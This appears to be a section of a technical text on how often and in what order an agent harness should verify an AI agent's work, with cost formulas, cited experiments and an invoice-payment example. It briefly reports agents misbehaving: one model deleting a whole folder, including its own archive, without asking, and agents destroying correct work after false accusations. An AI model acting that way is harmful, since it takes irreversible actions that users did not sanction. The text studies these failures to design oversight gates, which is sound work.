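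A company can check after every step, at intervals, before each irreversible action, or at the end. Checking every step finds errors soonest but takes the most work. A check at the end can reveal a missing invoice, but it comes too late to stop a wrong payment. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that agents left to themselves put little effort into verification and mostly saved it for the end.

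### The best interval for a reversible run

If the harness can undo everything, the best interval between checks depends on how much effort a check takes and how often steps go wrong. Let V be the effort of checking the work and saving a copy, measured in steps, r the probability that a step goes wrong (r was the review cost in an earlier formula), and T the number of steps between checks. If a check fails, the harness restores the last saved copy and the agent redoes all T steps.

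Spread over the segment, the check costs V/T per step. The segment contains an error with a probability of about rT, and redoing it costs T steps, which adds rT per step. The total is

extra cost per step ≈ V/T + rT

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(V/r), which gives an overhead of 2√(Vr). If a check takes a quarter as much work as a step and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is √(0.25/0.01) = 5 steps, and the overhead is about 10%.

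Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give an exact version, (1 + V/T)(1 − r)^(−T) − 1, which also counts errors made while redoing the work. For the same example, it gives these costs:

| Steps between checks | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 100 | 174% |

A rough estimate of r is good enough, because any interval from 3 to 8 steps costs within two percentage points of the best.

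The formula comes from research on supercomputers, where cosmic rays, for instance, can silently corrupt a calculation. Young and Daly's classic formula for crashes is √(2C/r), where C is the time it takes to save. *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) derives the version for silent errors. The 2 disappears because a crash stops the program immediately and wastes half a segment on average, while a silent error wastes the whole segment before the check finds it. The paper's method always verifies the work just before saving it, because otherwise the saved copy could contain the error, and restoring it would bring the error back. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) had already paired verification with saving in this way.

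### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a perfect check, rare errors that are equally likely at every step, and full rollback. It also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. Zhao and colleagues show that if the work is proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step. Reading back ledger entries one by one takes one call per entry, so delaying the checks doesn't reduce the number of calls. A single query that fetches all new entries takes nearly the same amount of work however many there are, so checking entries in batches reduces the total. If the query and comparison take as much work as four postings, and 1% of postings are wrong, the best batch size is √(4/0.01) = 20 invoices.

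Frequent checking can't make up for a low detection rate. The terminal agents described earlier caught about 61% of their own wrong solutions. If a check with that detection rate runs throughout a 100-step job with a 1% error rate per step, and no later check finds what it missed, about a third of the runs will still end with an undetected error. The harness can also keep older copies in case an error is found late. Benoit, Herault and colleagues study a scheme that deletes the oldest copy only after a later check succeeds, and returns to that copy if the check fails.

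If a person has to review false alarms, longer intervals between checks are better. If f is the false-alarm rate per check and a review takes as much effort as R steps, the average effort per check rises from V to V + fR. With f = 2% and R = 50, the best interval in the first example rises from 5 steps to 11.

### Experiments on how often to check

The formula did well in an experiment that met most of its assumptions. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which used the previous result. In calibration runs, 4.9% of steps went wrong and a check took as much work as 0.874 steps, so the simple formula gives an interval of 4.2 steps. Using a decision rule they had fixed in advance, the researchers selected an interval of 4. On 100 new chains, this policy took the least work of those that met their reliability target. It took the equivalent of 25.2 steps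 per chain, exactly as predicted, and one chain failed. But an ordinary program checked each segment perfectly, which is rarely possible in office work.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) tested intermediate checks with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Participants checked the agent's work either only at the end or also at points chosen using a model of how long it takes to confirm, diagnose and redo steps. The intermediate checks shortened the average task from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in this comparison contained an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, so the average saving in practice would be smaller.

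In a simulation of the 16-step image task, the same model's best schedule was a check after nearly every step if at most 70% of steps succeeded, but a single check at the end if 99% did. The basic formula gives a check every 10 steps in the second case, since a check took as long as a step. The simulated interval is longer because the user finds the first wrong step and the agent redoes only what follows, which is about half a segment on average. As with crashes, the best interval is then closer to √(2V/r), or 14 steps.

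When another model checks an agent's work, checking more often has brought only small gains. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared a single check at the end with a check every five steps. With the paper's improved verifier, the more frequent checks raised success from 24.9% to 26.5% on desktop tasks and from 54.0% to 54.9% on web tasks. On the web tasks, improving the verifier mattered more than checking more often, since agents with the ordinary verifier succeeded only 46.9% of the time even with checks every five steps.

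The assumption of a constant error rate fits agents poorly. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that failures cluster at a few risky moments. They let a small model do the work and called a larger one either at fixed intervals or when a classifier detected that the agent was stuck or had reached a milestone. They tried intervals of 3, 5 and 7 steps and reported the best:

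| Tasks | Fixed interval | Stuck or at a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 55.1% success, $0.07 per task | 58.2% success, $0.05 per task |
| Web | 52.5% success, $0.24 per task | 58.8% success, $0.21 per task |

Some of the gain may come from recognising that the agent is stuck, which the fixed-interval version didn't attempt.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) injected faults into more than 100 workflows to find the risky steps. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by those in the first. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. Prioritizing checks on the last step, then the first, then those that combine the most inputs gave higher accuracy than spacing checks evenly or randomly on the same budget. The main model had only 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for stronger models.

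The choice of checker can matter more than the timing of the check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Reminding the agent to check its work during the run raised average accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points, and reminders after every edit did about as well as periodic ones. A separate model that ran its own tests before the harness accepted the work raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 points and increased cost by at most 25%. These tasks favour a late check because the agent worked in a sandbox, where it could still repair its mistakes at the end.

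Checking too early can do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that nearly all the damage from interventions occurred in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Agents also correct some errors on their own. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later and went back to the airline's site. The harness can wait before checking reversible steps like this one.

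### Combining checks

The arithmetic for two independent checks extends to any number. If check i catches a share dᵢ of errors, the share that all n checks miss is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ). False alarms also accumulate, so twenty independent checks that each flag 1% of correct results will together flag about 18% of correct results.

A light check on each step works well with an occasional thorough one. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example in which 5% of steps are wrong. The light check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, accepts 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones. The thorough check takes as much work as 2 steps and is perfect. Using only the thorough check, every 5 steps, brings the total work to 1.81 steps for each step of the workflow. Using only the light check, twice on each step, brings it to 1.63 and leaves a small risk of error. Using the light check once per step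 and the thorough one every 51 steps brings it to 1.41 and leaves no errors. Benoit and colleagues similarly put partial checks between perfect ones, because a partial check can detect about 100 times as much per unit of work.

When a failed check ends the sequence, the total cost is lowest if checks run in order of their cost divided by the share of results they flag, starting with the lowest ratio. This usually puts simple programs before models and models before people. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested simple checking programs on 9,930 shell commands before the commands ran. Checking the syntax and whether the named program exists caught half of the invalid commands without flagging any valid ones. Adding a check of each command's options raised detection to 95.8%, but flagged 10% of valid commands.

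### The strictest check before payment

The harness should decide when to stop before an irreversible action, because agents often don't stop on their own. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions changed from archiving one file to deleting everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a gate on agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes. The gate blocked deletions and reversals of verified work until the agent cited evidence from its files or the user confirmed again. It cut the rate at which agents damaged correct work from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule requiring the same evidence cut the rate to 13.2%, but an agent can ignore a written rule.

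Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices, the agent gets 50 wrong, and the checks are independent. The rates and prices below are hypothetical. A reviewer resolves each flagged invoice at a cost of $5, so flagged invoices skip the later checks.

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Price per invoice | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
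| After reading: a program tests sums and looks for duplicates | 40% | 1% | almost nothing | 20 | 10 | $7 |
| Before posting: a second model rereads the PDF | 60% | 3% | 0.8 cents | 18 | 28 | $13 |
| Before payment: a clerk compares the payment with the PDF and the supplier register | 90% | 1% | 50 cents | 11 | 9 | $52 |

The three checks cost about $950, including reviews, and on average miss 1.2 of the 50 errors. They also stop about 47 correct invoices. The order of the checks affects timing more than price. Running the clerk's check first would add only $38, but with the current order, 38 of the errors never reach the ledger. If the checks aren't independent, then in the worst case every error the clerk misses is one the program and the model also missed, and 5 wrong payments go out instead of 1.2.

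The clerk's check is worth paying for only if a wrong payment costs the company more than about $52, so small invoices could skip it. For larger invoices, the harness should hold the payment until the check returns a pass, and keep holding it if the check returns "unknown". The read-back from the bank the next morning is still necessary.

The 90% detection rate may be optimistic, since the clerk would examine 924 payments to find 12 errors. The company can measure the actual rate by planting a few faulty payments, provided the harness blocks them even if the clerk approves them.
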